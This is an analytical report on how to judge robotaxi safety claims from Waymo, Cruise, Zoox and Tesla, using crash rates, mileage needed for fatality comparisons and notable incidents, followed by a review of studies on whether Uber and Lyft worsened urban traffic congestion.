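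Koopman and Liu questioned whether miles driven on old software are evidence that new software is safe. A new version could make the cars more dangerous overnight, so Koopman suggested that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's robotics center, suggested that a flawed update might be the cause. Waymo did not directly address her suggestion but said that every major update goes through "rigorous testing and readiness review".

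Waymo now drives enough miles to make it practical to restart the count of common crashes after a software update. At 4 million miles a week and its current crash rate, Waymo would have about 11 injury crashes in four weeks, compared with about 60 for human drivers over the same distance. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the increase would appear in the data within a month. But as of late November 2026, Waymo's newest figures ended in June, so the public would learn of the change much later.

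Cummings also argued that a company can't call its car safe without describing "the nature of human babysitting" behind it, meaning the remote staff who help robotaxis when they get stuck. Waymo replied that the German firm TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance program and found that it followed industry best practices. An audit of that kind doesn't show the public how often staff intervene or how many cars each person handles. Waymo's crash rate covers the whole service, including the remote staff, so it is a fair measure of the risk to other road users. But it can't show how well the software would do alone, or whether the rate would rise if each employee had to help more cars.

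### Crash counts without mileage

The Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive or whether a person was driving, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Without mileage, a crash count combines three factors that Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) separate in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*: how readily people report incidents, how widely a system is used, and how often exposure to it causes harm. A safety claim concerns only the third factor.

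Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has mostly promoted the design of its vehicle, including crash protection for every seat, rather than a crash rate. IIHS counted 10 reportable Zoox crashes through 2024, none of them in driverless operation. That would be half the human crash rate if Zoox drove 5 million miles in that time, but about two and a half times the human rate if it drove 1 million. The federal data are consistent with either mileage, so they don't show whether Zoox's cars crashed more or less often than human drivers.

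In April 2023, Cruise said that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles, and 92% fewer collisions in which its car was the main contributor. IIHS later counted 41 reportable driverless Cruise crashes, 38 of them in 2023, and judged that the Cruise car was or may have been the main contributor to nine. With 41 crashes, Cruise would have needed about 10 million driverless miles to match the overall human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles. IIHS had no mileage data it could use to check Cruise's claim.

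A 2024 study by Chen and Shladover, cited in Jang's insurance paper, compared crash rates in San Francisco for Uber drivers, Waymo and Cruise. Cruise's crash reports deserve caution, because federal regulators found that the company had not fully reported the 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

### Tesla's claims

Tesla makes safety claims about two products. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers customers' cars while a human driver supervises, and its robotaxi service carries paying passengers, now partly in a purpose-built car called the Cybercab.

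Tesla's finance chief reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, showed a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal challenged these figures in a June 2026 letter to federal regulators (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Drawing on a Reuters investigation, they wrote that Tesla compared its own crashes in which an airbag opened with human crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a much broader group. If human drivers had one airbag crash and two towing crashes per million miles, an equally safe car would also have one airbag crash, but Tesla's method would show it crashing half as often.

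The senators listed other choices that favor Tesla. The company compared its fairly new cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older. It counted a crash against FSD only if the software was on within five seconds of impact, while the federal reporting window is 30 seconds. It also relied on data that cars transmit automatically, and a severe crash can cut off the transmission. Even with these problems fixed, the comparison would measure the software and a supervising driver together, so it could not show that Tesla's cars are safe with nobody at the wheel.

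Critics of the robotaxi service have made a similar mistake in the other direction. Tesla reported 14 crashes in roughly the first eight months of its robotaxi service in Austin, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The news site Electrek estimated the fleet's mileage and calculated a rate of one crash per 57,000 miles. TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* reported that this is four times the rate Tesla gives for minor collisions by human drivers, one per 229,000 miles.

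This calculation compares crashes that a company must report with a figure for human drivers that may leave out many minor ones. If only 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were reportable by the IIHS standard, the rate would be about 3.8 per million miles, close to the rate for human drivers in Austin. The true share was probably higher, because the federal order had stopped requiring reports of many trivial crashes. Tesla also had safety monitors in the cars, who may have prevented some crashes. The estimate was a reason for concern, but not a reliable measure.

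For most of that time, outsiders could not apply the IIHS standard because Tesla asked regulators to keep its crash descriptions confidential. When the descriptions became public in 2026, they showed that remote operators had been driving in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In one, the operator drove over a curb and into a metal fence. Tesla also revised its report on a 2-mile-per-hour collision, first listed as property damage only, to say that someone had gone to the hospital (Fortune, 2026).

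In July 2026 Tesla said that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without human supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" meant any crash that a person would report to police, the claim would be weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. At the human rate for Austin, 1.3 such crashes would be expected over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 27% chance of having none.

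Federal reports filed that month give the claim some support. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, found two incidents, and in both a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla.

Tesla has since reported much more unsupervised driving, nearly 3.2 million kilometers (about 2 million miles) by the end of September, according to 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. On November 19, Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, reported eight Cybercab crashes and more than 40 crashes across all Tesla robotaxis. Four of the eight involved driverless cars, all in Austin, and the other four cars had human supervisors aboard. Many were slight, including contact with an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour, but one person went to the hospital with a minor injury.

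The report also says that every remote takeover in the crash data ended in a collision. A crash database would show this however skilled the operators were, because it leaves out takeovers that ended without a crash.

Tesla's mileage total still does not produce a usable crash rate. Dividing the four driverless Cybercab crashes by 2 million miles gives 2 per million, a lower rate than that of human drivers in Austin. But the mileage includes other Tesla models, whose driverless crashes are not among the four. Dividing all 40 crashes by the same mileage gives 20 per million, but many of those crashes happened with a supervisor aboard, and the total excludes supervised miles. To match crashes to miles, researchers would need Tesla's mileage by month and place, with supervised and driverless driving listed separately. IIHS has asked regulators to require that breakdown from every operator.

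## Do robotaxis prevent deaths, and which harms do crash counts miss?

Fewer injuries per mile should also mean fewer deaths, and some commentators already treat that as established. The Economist wrote in October 2025 that robotaxis "are almost certainly saving lives", as quoted by Zipper. In The New York Times, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compared Waymo's data to early clinical trial results that lead researchers to stop a study because the treatment works, according to CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles*.

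Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts about 1,023. Deaths are far rarer, at about one per 80 million miles for American drivers. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 would bring about 3.4 deaths. Even if Waymo had prevented all of them, the difference would be hard to tell from luck.

If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as the average American driver, they would still have about a 3% chance of covering that distance without a death, a 15% chance of at most one death and a 34% chance of at most two. A record of no deaths would have been only weak evidence of improvement, because its strength depends so much on the benchmark. If the right benchmark were one death per 100 million miles, the chance of seeing none would be 7%. A record of one death would have been almost no evidence of improvement.

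### How many miles are enough

In 2016, when Google's self-driving project (now Waymo) had driven only about 1.3 million miles, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far such cars would have to go to prove themselves. Their report for the research organization RAND starts with the easiest case, a fleet that never kills anyone. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a death, the chance of driving n miles without one is R multiplied by itself n times. A long enough run without deaths would therefore be very unlikely for a fleet as dangerous as human drivers. The number of miles needed for a confidence level C is:

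n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The human rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, the formula gives 275 million miles. It would take 100 cars about 12.5 years to cover that distance, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, estimated that evidence on its fatality rate would take perhaps 20 years without a single death. He called the company's message that it was already saving lives "disingenuous" in effect. At its 2026 pace of more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo would cover the 275 million miles the formula requires in less than 16 months, but the formula holds only if nobody dies over that distance.

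Kalra and Paddock next asked how many miles it would take to measure a fleet's death rate to within 20%. The relative uncertainty in a count x is about 1.96 divided by the square root of x, so the measurement requires (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96 deaths. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count. A safer fleet would have to drive more, because its deaths would be less frequent.

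Showing only that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes fewer miles, and how many depends on how much safer it is. Kalra and Paddock's test requires the upper end of the fleet's confidence interval to fall below the human rate. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths would need about 5 billion miles to pass. If deaths fell by 80%, as Waymo's injury crashes have, about 520 million might be enough. Over that distance, average drivers would be expected to have 6.5 deaths and would have two or fewer only 4% of the time, while the safer fleet would have two or fewer 86% of the time.

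Koopman more recently estimated, Zipper reports, that clear comparisons will be possible at around 2 billion miles. Average drivers would have 25 deaths over that distance, so a fleet with 16 or fewer would be convincingly better. Waymo would reach 2 billion miles in about eight years at its current pace, or sooner if it keeps expanding. By then its cars would have run many versions of the software. Koopman has also suggested restarting the count after every major update, in which case probably no single version would ever drive far enough for a clear comparison.

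### The fatal crashes so far

At least three fatal crashes had involved a driverless Waymo by late November 2026. The Waymo was empty in all three, and neither police nor the press blamed it for any of them.

The first fatal US crash in federal records involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat happened in San Francisco in January 2025. A speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, and a Waymo was one of six vehicles struck, according to NBC Bay Area. A passenger in another car and a dog died. An Uber test car had killed the pedestrian Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, but it had a safety driver aboard, according to the incident tracker Humanoid Liability.

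The second was also in Tempe, at about 1:20 a.m. on September 14, 2025. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's account that its car was slowing to turn right, with its signal on, and yielding to a pedestrian. A motorcycle hit the car's rear left corner, and the rider fell into the road. Boing Boing (2025) reported that another car then ran over and killed the rider, and that its driver fled.

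The third came in Dallas on August 7, 2026. Police said a vehicle hit a man crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo going the other way, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the Waymo was traveling at about 24 mph when it detected the man 150 feet ahead, and that it began to slow in case he crossed into its lane. An SUV going about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone threw him about 30 feet. By then the Waymo had slowed to about 5 mph, and he struck its left rear side.

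Waymo's published comparison covers 271.3 million miles in five areas. Dallas is not one of them, so the comparison excludes this crash and the miles Waymo has driven there. That leaves two known fatal crashes. They are probably two of Waymo's three crashes with a serious injury or death, all of which happened in the San Francisco Bay Area or around Phoenix, which includes Tempe. If so, Waymo's data could include at most one more fatal crash, apart from any cases marked "unknown".

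A fourth may follow from a crash in Phoenix on November 16, 2026, which involved two Waymos and left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). The Waymos had stopped at an intersection when an oncoming car hit one of them at speed and pushed it into the other, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. The critically injured person was reportedly the driver of the oncoming car. Because Waymo's rate counts crashed vehicles, this collision could add two to its total.

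### Is Waymo's death rate worse than average?

Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made the case against Waymo in Zipper's January 2026 article. Waymo's cars had by then driven about 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, or one per 64 million miles, which is worse than the American average of one death per 80 million. Raifman prefers deaths per mile, which he called "the most accurate measure of safety that we have", to Waymo's combined category of serious injuries and deaths. Zipper adds that data on serious injuries are more likely to be missing than data on deaths.

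Waymo has a reason to combine deaths with serious injuries, since a count of serious injuries alone would make a system look safer if it turned serious injuries into deaths. But the combined figure can't be used as a death rate. If Waymo's fatal crashes had fallen by 95%, as the combined category did, we would expect a small fraction of one fatal crash in 271.3 million miles, and two would be very surprising.

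Raifman's calculation is also flawed, because it compares figures that count deaths differently. The national figure divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles. The Waymo figure attributes a whole death to a Waymo car if it was one of the vehicles involved. The San Francisco crash involved seven vehicles, so counting this way for every vehicle would turn one death into seven. The three known crashes involved 12 vehicles and killed three people.

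A fair human benchmark would count every vehicle in a fatal crash. If fatal crashes involved 1.5 vehicles on average and one death each, human drivers would be in one every 53 million miles, slightly more often than Waymo's one every 64 million. The comparison is probably biased in Waymo's favor, because the national average includes deaths on high-speed rural highways.

Even if its assumptions were right, the calculation showed little, because a fleet with an average death rate would be expected to have 1.6 deaths in 127 million miles and would have two or more almost half the time. Raifman and Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, agreed that Waymo had not driven far enough for a clear conclusion. Victor said the company would be able to report on fatal crashes separately as its mileage grew.

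Waymo's fatal crash rate has since improved to one per 136 million miles by Raifman's method, based on two known fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. That is much better than the national average, but one more fatal crash would bring the rate to one per 90 million miles, and two more would bring it to one per 68 million, which is worse than average again.

### Indirect evidence about deaths

There are still reasons to expect fewer deaths, since a robotaxi is never drunk or tired. Kalra and Paddock cite federal figures showing that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. They warn against adding these up, because one crash can involve several factors, and none of them is necessarily the cause.

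Waymo has also simulated real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the human drivers with its own system. It reports that the system avoided 100% of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but a simulation built from human crashes can't include new kinds of crash that only a robotaxi would have.

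Henry Liu, the University of Michigan engineer, suggested that robotaxi crashes could be deadlier than others because passengers might not wear seat belts. Studies have found that ride-hailing passengers wear them less often than people in private cars. Waymo says it requires everyone in its cars to wear one, but it does not report how many do.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the claim. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* relies on data about serious injuries, which occur in crashes involving Waymo's cars at about a tenth of the human rate per mile. That is good evidence that the cars are safer, but it doesn't support a count of lives saved. CleanTechnica's article makes a similar point in reply to Slotkin, that it takes a great many miles to be confident in a trend for rare events.

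### What a car does after a collision

Crash data show that a collision happened and how badly it hurt someone, but include little about what the car did next. The car's actions after the collision were the main issue in the incident that damaged Cruise most.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise robotaxi. Zipper recounts that the robotaxi then rolled about 20 feet to the curb with the pedestrian pinned underneath, whereas a human driver probably would have stayed put. The pedestrian survived and received a settlement of roughly $10 million.

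In a crash count, this is one serious-injury collision that a human driver started. The entry could have been the same if the robotaxi had stopped at once, because the severity field records only the worst injury to anyone involved. But the dragging could have happened again, because every Cruise car running the same software might have pulled over in the same way.

Cruise then filed incomplete federal reports, and California regulators fined it after concluding that it had been less than truthful with them too. The company closed 14 months after the crash. The episode matters for the robotaxi crash rates that Waymo and IIHS calculate, because both start from reports that the operators write. NHTSA can investigate a report, but it first needs a reason to doubt it.

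People compared the Dallas crash with Cruise's because in both a human driver knocked a pedestrian into a robotaxi's path. According to Alvarez, the industry veteran Brad Templeton argued that the two cases were otherwise largely different, since Waymo's car stopped immediately and the company shared speeds and distances with the police and the public. But the crash is only a partial test of Waymo's response, because the man hit the side of the car and did not end up beneath it.

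In November 2025, a Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. It stayed there until emergency crews lifted it, and a passerby who heard screaming had to call for help, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The federal report lists the injury as moderate, so it counts the same as any other injury crash in Waymo's statistics. A human driver who heard the screams would probably have moved the car within seconds.

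### Harms without a collision

Crash data miss some dangerous driving because nobody has been hit yet. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. Drivers have to stop for these buses because children may be crossing the road, but a car that fails to stop will usually pass without hitting anyone. Waymo's cars could therefore have a serious fault of this kind despite their low rate of pedestrian injuries.

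Public data don't show whether Waymo's cars ignored stopped school buses more often than human drivers do, because that comparison requires knowing how often each encounters a stopped bus. The recall did not depend on this comparison. Once the pattern was known, Waymo could change the software in every car, and no similar fix exists for human drivers who ignore school buses.

Waymo filed another recall on May 6, 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane they could not safely cross. Driving into deep water can make a car lose control. All the affected cars had already received an interim fix. The fault was in how the cars responded to the water, since they could detect it. A crash rate could hardly have shown this, because deep floods are rare in the cities where Waymo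 does most of its driving.

Cars that stop when they should move also cause harm. During a large power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, many Waymos froze and blocked major intersections when the traffic lights went dark. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, suggested that the remote staff who help the cars may have contributed. That is plausible, because a power cut makes many cars need help at once.

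Waymo's crash totals include collisions with its stopped cars, but not the delay to everyone stuck behind them. A fleet stalled in traffic would also hardly affect the crash rate, because it would add no miles and few or no crashes.

Delays caused by robotaxis are most serious when they hold up an ambulance or a fire engine. If a patient dies because the ambulance arrived late, the death will not appear in any crash record. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) lists such disruptions in San Francisco and Dallas, but the entry is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and does not give the number of incidents or the length of the delays. It justifies asking fire departments for their records but is not enough to estimate the harm. Zipper also mentions a robotaxi that drove through a crime scene while police had their guns drawn.

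According to the same OECD entry, sudden braking has injured Waymo's test drivers and safety operators. The rider-only comparison excludes these injuries. That is right for judging the service passengers use, but testing in new cities can injure people too.

### What investigators can learn from one crash

In January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on January 28. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) puts the number of cars with the same generation of driving system at 3,067. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, also opened an inquiry.

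The crash is one of about seven in Waymo's figures in which a pedestrian was hurt, compared with the 93 that the benchmark predicts. That is good evidence that the cars are careful around pedestrians in general. But a regulator can't use it to determine whether they drive too fast past a school when children are arriving, because that setting makes up a tiny share of the miles. An investigator can look at the car's speed, what it detected and when it braked, and ask whether the other 3,066 cars would have done the same.

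The NTSB also reports that after the collision, a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the curb. In Scottsdale, by contrast, a passerby called for help. Two cases can't establish how reliably Waymo's staff respond, but the company could publish a relevant figure, the time between an injury and the first call to emergency services.

Individual cases are a poor guide to how common a problem is. KQED reported an outcry and calls for tighter regulation in October 2025 after a Waymo killed Kitkat, a well-known neighborhood cat in San Francisco. Human drivers also kill cats, but those deaths rarely make the news. A city that based its rules on such stories could restrict cars that injure fewer people than the ones they replace.

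## Did ride-hailing reduce traffic, as its firms said it would?

Ride-hailing mostly increased traffic. In San Francisco, the most closely studied city, Uber and Lyft accounted for about 64% of the growth in traffic delay between 2010 and 2016. The effect elsewhere was usually smaller, and freeway traffic in some less populated California counties may have eased after Uber arrived. No credible estimate shows a reduction close to what the firms forecast.

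The result is also relevant to robotaxis. Gregory Erhardt, the engineer who led the San Francisco research, called the rise of ride-hailing "a leading indicator of the transition to autonomous vehicles" in the University of Kentucky's *Uber, Lyft Contributing to Congestion in Major US City*.

### What Uber and Lyft promised

In a July 2015 post, Uber set a goal of taking a million cars off New York's roads, said uberPOOL would "help eliminate our city's congestion problem for good", and wrote that "traditional car ownership can be a thing of the past". A year later Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive, told a World Economic Forum meeting that people might keep a car the way some keep a horse, for weekend rides.

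The firms said they would reduce traffic in three ways, mainly by pooling trips. Uber had noticed that more than half of its trips had a "look-a-like", another trip on a similar route at about the same time, and reasoned that one car could serve both. In his 2016 TED talk, transcribed by VoiceTube, Kalanick described the aim as "getting more people into fewer cars".

The firms also expected people to give up their own cars. In his 2016 essay *The Third Transportation Revolution*, Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer called the car a "$9,000 ball and chain", referring to its average yearly cost. The third way ride-hailing was supposed to reduce traffic was by taking people to the train. Kalanick complained in his talk that mass transit did not reach everybody's doorstep, and a short Uber trip to a station could fill that gap.

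Zimmer's forecast about car ownership depended on his expectation that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, at a lower cost than owning a car, which did not happen.

All three mechanisms work only if the passenger would otherwise have driven. They also have to offset the extra driving by Uber drivers, who, unlike someone giving a neighbor a lift to work, are on the road only because of their passengers. Kalanick did propose a real carpool service, uberCOMMUTE, in which people would pick up neighbors on drives they were already making.

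### San Francisco, street by street

Erhardt and colleagues tested the firms' claim in San Francisco, where both started. They inferred about 170,000 trips on an average weekday from the apps' data, according to The Press Democrat's *Uber and Lyft have made San Francisco's traffic much worse, study says*. They assigned each trip to the shortest route between its pickup and drop-off to estimate the number of ride-hailing cars and stops on each stretch of street at five times of day.

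To measure how much each street had slowed, they then bought speed records, drawn from vehicles' GPS signals, for six weeks at the end of 2010 and the same weeks of 2016. The stretches of street averaged 0.3 miles, or about three blocks, and the final data set matched about 7,100 combinations of stretch and time of day across the two years.

The counterfactual came from the city's travel model, which predicted how much traffic each street would have carried in 2016 if Uber and Lyft had never arrived.

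Speeds and traffic volumes are not directly comparable, because a road slows down gradually at first and then sharply. Traffic engineers describe this with a formula:

T = T₀ × (1 + α(V/C)^β)

T is the travel time, T₀ is the time on an empty road, V is the number of vehicles, C is the road's capacity, and α and β are constants. With the commonly used values of 0.15 for α and 4 for β, a drive that takes 10 minutes on an empty road takes 11.5 minutes when the road is at capacity. Adding 20% more cars increases that to about 13.1 minutes. On a road at half its capacity, the same 20% would add about six seconds. The researchers used the formula in reverse to calculate the number of vehicles that would produce each observed travel time.

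The travel model alone did not explain the slowdown, since the traffic volumes implied by actual speeds had grown 78% more than it predicted. Once the researchers added ride-hailing to the analysis, each extra vehicle in the model's forecast corresponded to about 0.92 vehicles on the street, which is statistically indistinguishable from one. The model therefore seems to have predicted the ordinary growth in traffic well.

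Each additional ride-hailing car added an estimated net 0.69 vehicles to traffic (95% confidence interval about 0.55 to 0.83), so it replaced only about 0.31 of another vehicle. The net figure would have been zero if each ride-hailing car had replaced one other car, and negative if ride-hailing had reduced traffic, as the firms promised.

Pickups and drop-offs also made traffic worse. Each one on a major arterial, a main through street, disrupted the curb lane for about 145 seconds, compared with 79 seconds on a smaller arterial. Getting in or out takes about a minute, but the cars queued behind then need time to get moving again. At 145 seconds each, ten stops an hour on one stretch would disrupt its curb lane for about 24 minutes.

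Finally, the researchers set the ride-hailing terms to zero and recalculated traffic for the whole city. The table gives their results for an average weekday.

| | Miles driven | Hours of delay | Average speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4,923,449 | 64,863 | 24.0 |
| 2016 without ride-hailing (estimated) | 5,280,836 | 79,449 | 22.9 |
| 2016 with ride-hailing | 5,559,412 | 105,377 | 20.9 |

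Delay rose by 40,514 hours a day, and 25,928 of those hours disappear when ride-hailing does:

(105,377 − 79,449) / (105,377 − 64,863) = 25,928 / 40,514 ≈ 64%

The same calculation for miles driven gives only 44%. Ride-hailing's share of the delay is larger because its cars gather on streets that are already crowded, where each one delays other drivers more, and because they stop in traffic.

The 64% estimate is less certain than the calculation makes it look. An earlier report by much the same team, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *TNCs and Congestion* (2018), attributed 51% of the added delay to ride-hailing. But both analyses attributed about a quarter of the city's total delay in 2016 to ride-hailing, counting the delay that already existed in 2010.

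### Deliveries and tourists

When the county published its report, Uber objected that it ignored "the spike in tourism or the growth of freight deliveries", according to Dezeen's *Uber and Lyft blamed for San Francisco's congested streets*. Lyft made the same objection to the 2019 paper in a statement to FreightWaves, and said it was working with cities on congestion pricing.

The objection about tourists is weak because visitors made only 4.5% of the trips within the city in 2010. Visitor numbers grew by 22% between 2010 and 2016, but Erhardt and colleagues calculated that this growth would add at most 1% to all trips, and many visitors walk, take transit or use ride-hailing. By comparison, Uber and Lyft made 15% of all vehicle trips within the city.

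Deliveries are harder to rule out. The travel model includes the truck traffic that comes with more jobs but not the shift to online shopping, which the researchers could not measure because they had no data on commercial vehicles. More delivery vans might also mean fewer drives to the store, so it is unclear whether the shift increased or reduced traffic.

But delivery vans could explain the result only if they had multiplied on the same streets and at the same hours as the Uber and Lyft cars. The slowdown linked to ride-hailing was disproportionately large in the evening, and 43% of ride-hailing miles fell between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., when delivery vans are fairly scarce. Deliveries may well account for some of the 64%, but probably not most of it.

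### Studies that found less traffic, or no effect

Lyft also pointed to research suggesting that ride-hailing reduces congestion, KQED reported in 2018. The best-known example is *An empirical analysis of on-demand ride sharing and traffic congestion* (Li, Hong and Zhang, 2016), which covered 87 American urban areas from 2004 to 2014. Because Uber reached different cities in different years, the paper compared the change in congestion after Uber arrived with the change over the same years in places it had not yet reached, an approach called difference-in-differences.

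Total delay was about 1.2% lower where Uber had arrived, but the interval around that estimate runs from almost zero to about 2.4%. Another standard measure, the ratio of rush-hour travel time to travel time on an empty road, did not change significantly. Li and colleagues suggested several reasons for the improvement, including fuller cars, fewer private cars and high prices at busy times that persuade some people to travel later, but they had no data to test any of them. Some of the research they cited on car ownership was about car-sharing clubs, whose members drive the borrowed cars themselves, so there is no extra driver.

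Erhardt and colleagues gave two reasons for the different result. Li's team averaged congestion over whole metropolitan areas, although ride-hailing cars cluster downtown. They also recorded only whether Uber had arrived, which treats a city with a few hundred drivers like one with tens of thousands. Li's team had partly accounted for the second problem by using Google searches for Uber as a measure of its popularity, and again found slightly less congestion. But their data end in 2014, when ride-hailing was still small in most cities.

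New York published its official study in January 2016, after agreeing with Uber the previous summer to conduct one. The mayor's office attributed slower traffic in Manhattan to population growth, tourism, deliveries and construction, and concluded that ride-hailing had not driven the recent increase in congestion. The study assumed that app-based cars mostly replaced yellow taxis, and it found no evidence that their stops caused congestion. Erhardt and colleagues found otherwise on both points in San Francisco, although New York had far more taxis to replace. They also cite the consultant Bruce Schaller's later analysis of New York's trip records, which concluded that ride-hailing had added miles and worsened congestion.

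The most optimistic results come from simulations. *Impacts of transportation network companies on urban mobility* (Diao, Kong and Zhao, 2021) cites one estimate that sharing could reduce New York's taxi traffic by 40% or more, and another that ten-seat vans could replace almost 85% of the taxi fleet. Both assume that people make the same trips as before. A simulation of Lisbon also assumed that everyone takes part and that one operator assigns all the cars. These simulations show what pooling could achieve under central management, which is useful to a city planning a service, but they are not evidence about Uber and Lyft, whose passengers can choose to ride alone.

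### What happened when the cars disappeared

A city that suddenly loses ride-hailing is a more direct test, because most other things stay the same from one week to the next. On May 7, 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, rejected a measure that would have let Uber and Lyft keep using their own background checks for drivers. Both companies then suspended service, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Measuring the Impact of Disruption of Uber/Lyft in Austin, Texas*.

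Tarduno (2021), in *The congestion costs of Uber and Lyft*, used detailed traffic data from before and after the two companies left Austin. He estimated that they had reduced daytime speeds there by about 2.3%, which adds less than half a minute to a 20-minute drive. Smaller ride-hailing companies moved in after they left, so the total effect of ride-hailing may have been somewhat larger. In an interview with Streetsblog San Francisco (2021), Tarduno described the congestion as mild and said it should be weighed against the benefit to riders, who value these services well above the fare they pay.

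In India, strikes by drivers for Uber and its local rival Ola briefly took their cars off the road. Agarwal, Mani and Telang (2023), in *The Impact of Ride-Hailing Services on Congestion*, used Google Maps to track travel times in three cities. In the most congested areas at the busiest hours, trips were 10.1% to 14.8% faster during the strikes. Agarwal and Mani write in *When Cabs Head Nowhere* that the average improvement across a whole city and all hours was only about 3.5%. They compared Mumbai, where drivers struck in October 2018, with nearby Pune, where there was no strike and traffic barely changed.

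Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gain during strikes partly to the absence of empty cabs looking for passengers. Robotaxis also drive around empty between trips. Strikes probably exaggerate the lasting effect, because some passengers may postpone a trip for a few days but not forever, and other drivers would start to use the emptier roads if ride-hailing vanished for good. The researchers therefore describe their figures as the most that a city could gain by restricting the services. Most Indian ride-hailing drivers also work full time, unlike those in the United States.

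### Many cities, and places outside the dense ones

Diao and colleagues also compared cities, but with better data than Li's team had used. They used monthly federal records for 44 American metropolitan areas and included the arrival of Lyft as well as Uber. Ride-hailing raised the ratio of congested to free-flowing travel time by 0.9% and lengthened the congested part of the day by 4.5%. In an area with four congested hours a day, that would be about 11 more minutes of congestion. The added time grew in the years after the service arrived, as one would expect if more passengers meant more traffic.

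Neither comparison fully accounts for the fact that the companies chose where to operate. If Uber went first to places where traffic was about to get worse anyway, it would appear to have caused congestion that it didn't. Both teams tried to correct for this with an instrumental variable, something that influences where a company goes but affects traffic in no other way. Li's team used unemployment, reasoning that Uber finds drivers more easily where jobs are scarce. But people without jobs don't commute, so unemployment also reduces traffic directly. The corrected estimate implies that Uber cut delay by about half, which is not believable.

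Diao's team based its correction on the distance to the nearest city with an Uber headquarters or regional office. The corrected estimate implies that congested hours rose by about 60%, which is not much more believable. The uncorrected results, about 1% less delay in the other study and 4.5% more congested time in Diao's, are better guides. Diao's deserves more weight because its data are monthly, cover more of the road network and run through 2016.

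The companies' own count also suggests that location matters most. In 2019 Uber and Lyft paid the transportation consultancy Fehr & Peers to measure their share of miles driven in six American metropolitan areas (KTVU, *San Francisco County hardest hit by congestion from ride-hailing*). Across whole regions the share ranged from 1.1% around Seattle to 2.7% around San Francisco (Lovejoy, 2019, *Uber and Lyft admit they cause more city-center congestion than predicted*). In San Francisco itself, it was about 13%. The city's transportation authority had estimated 6% for 2016 (ABC7 News, 2019). The share was also large in Boston and Washington, and smaller in Chicago, Seattle and Los Angeles, where more people own cars (Streetsblog USA, 2019, *Uber/Lyft Responsible For A Large Share of Traffic*).

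Ride-hailing's share of miles driven limits how much it can have affected traffic, but doesn't measure that effect, because some passengers would otherwise have driven. Where ride-hailing makes up 1% or 2% of driving, it can't have changed congestion much in either direction. The effect varied even within San Francisco, where the county authority found that ride-hailing had little effect in the western and southern neighborhoods but caused up to 73% of the added congestion in the financial district.

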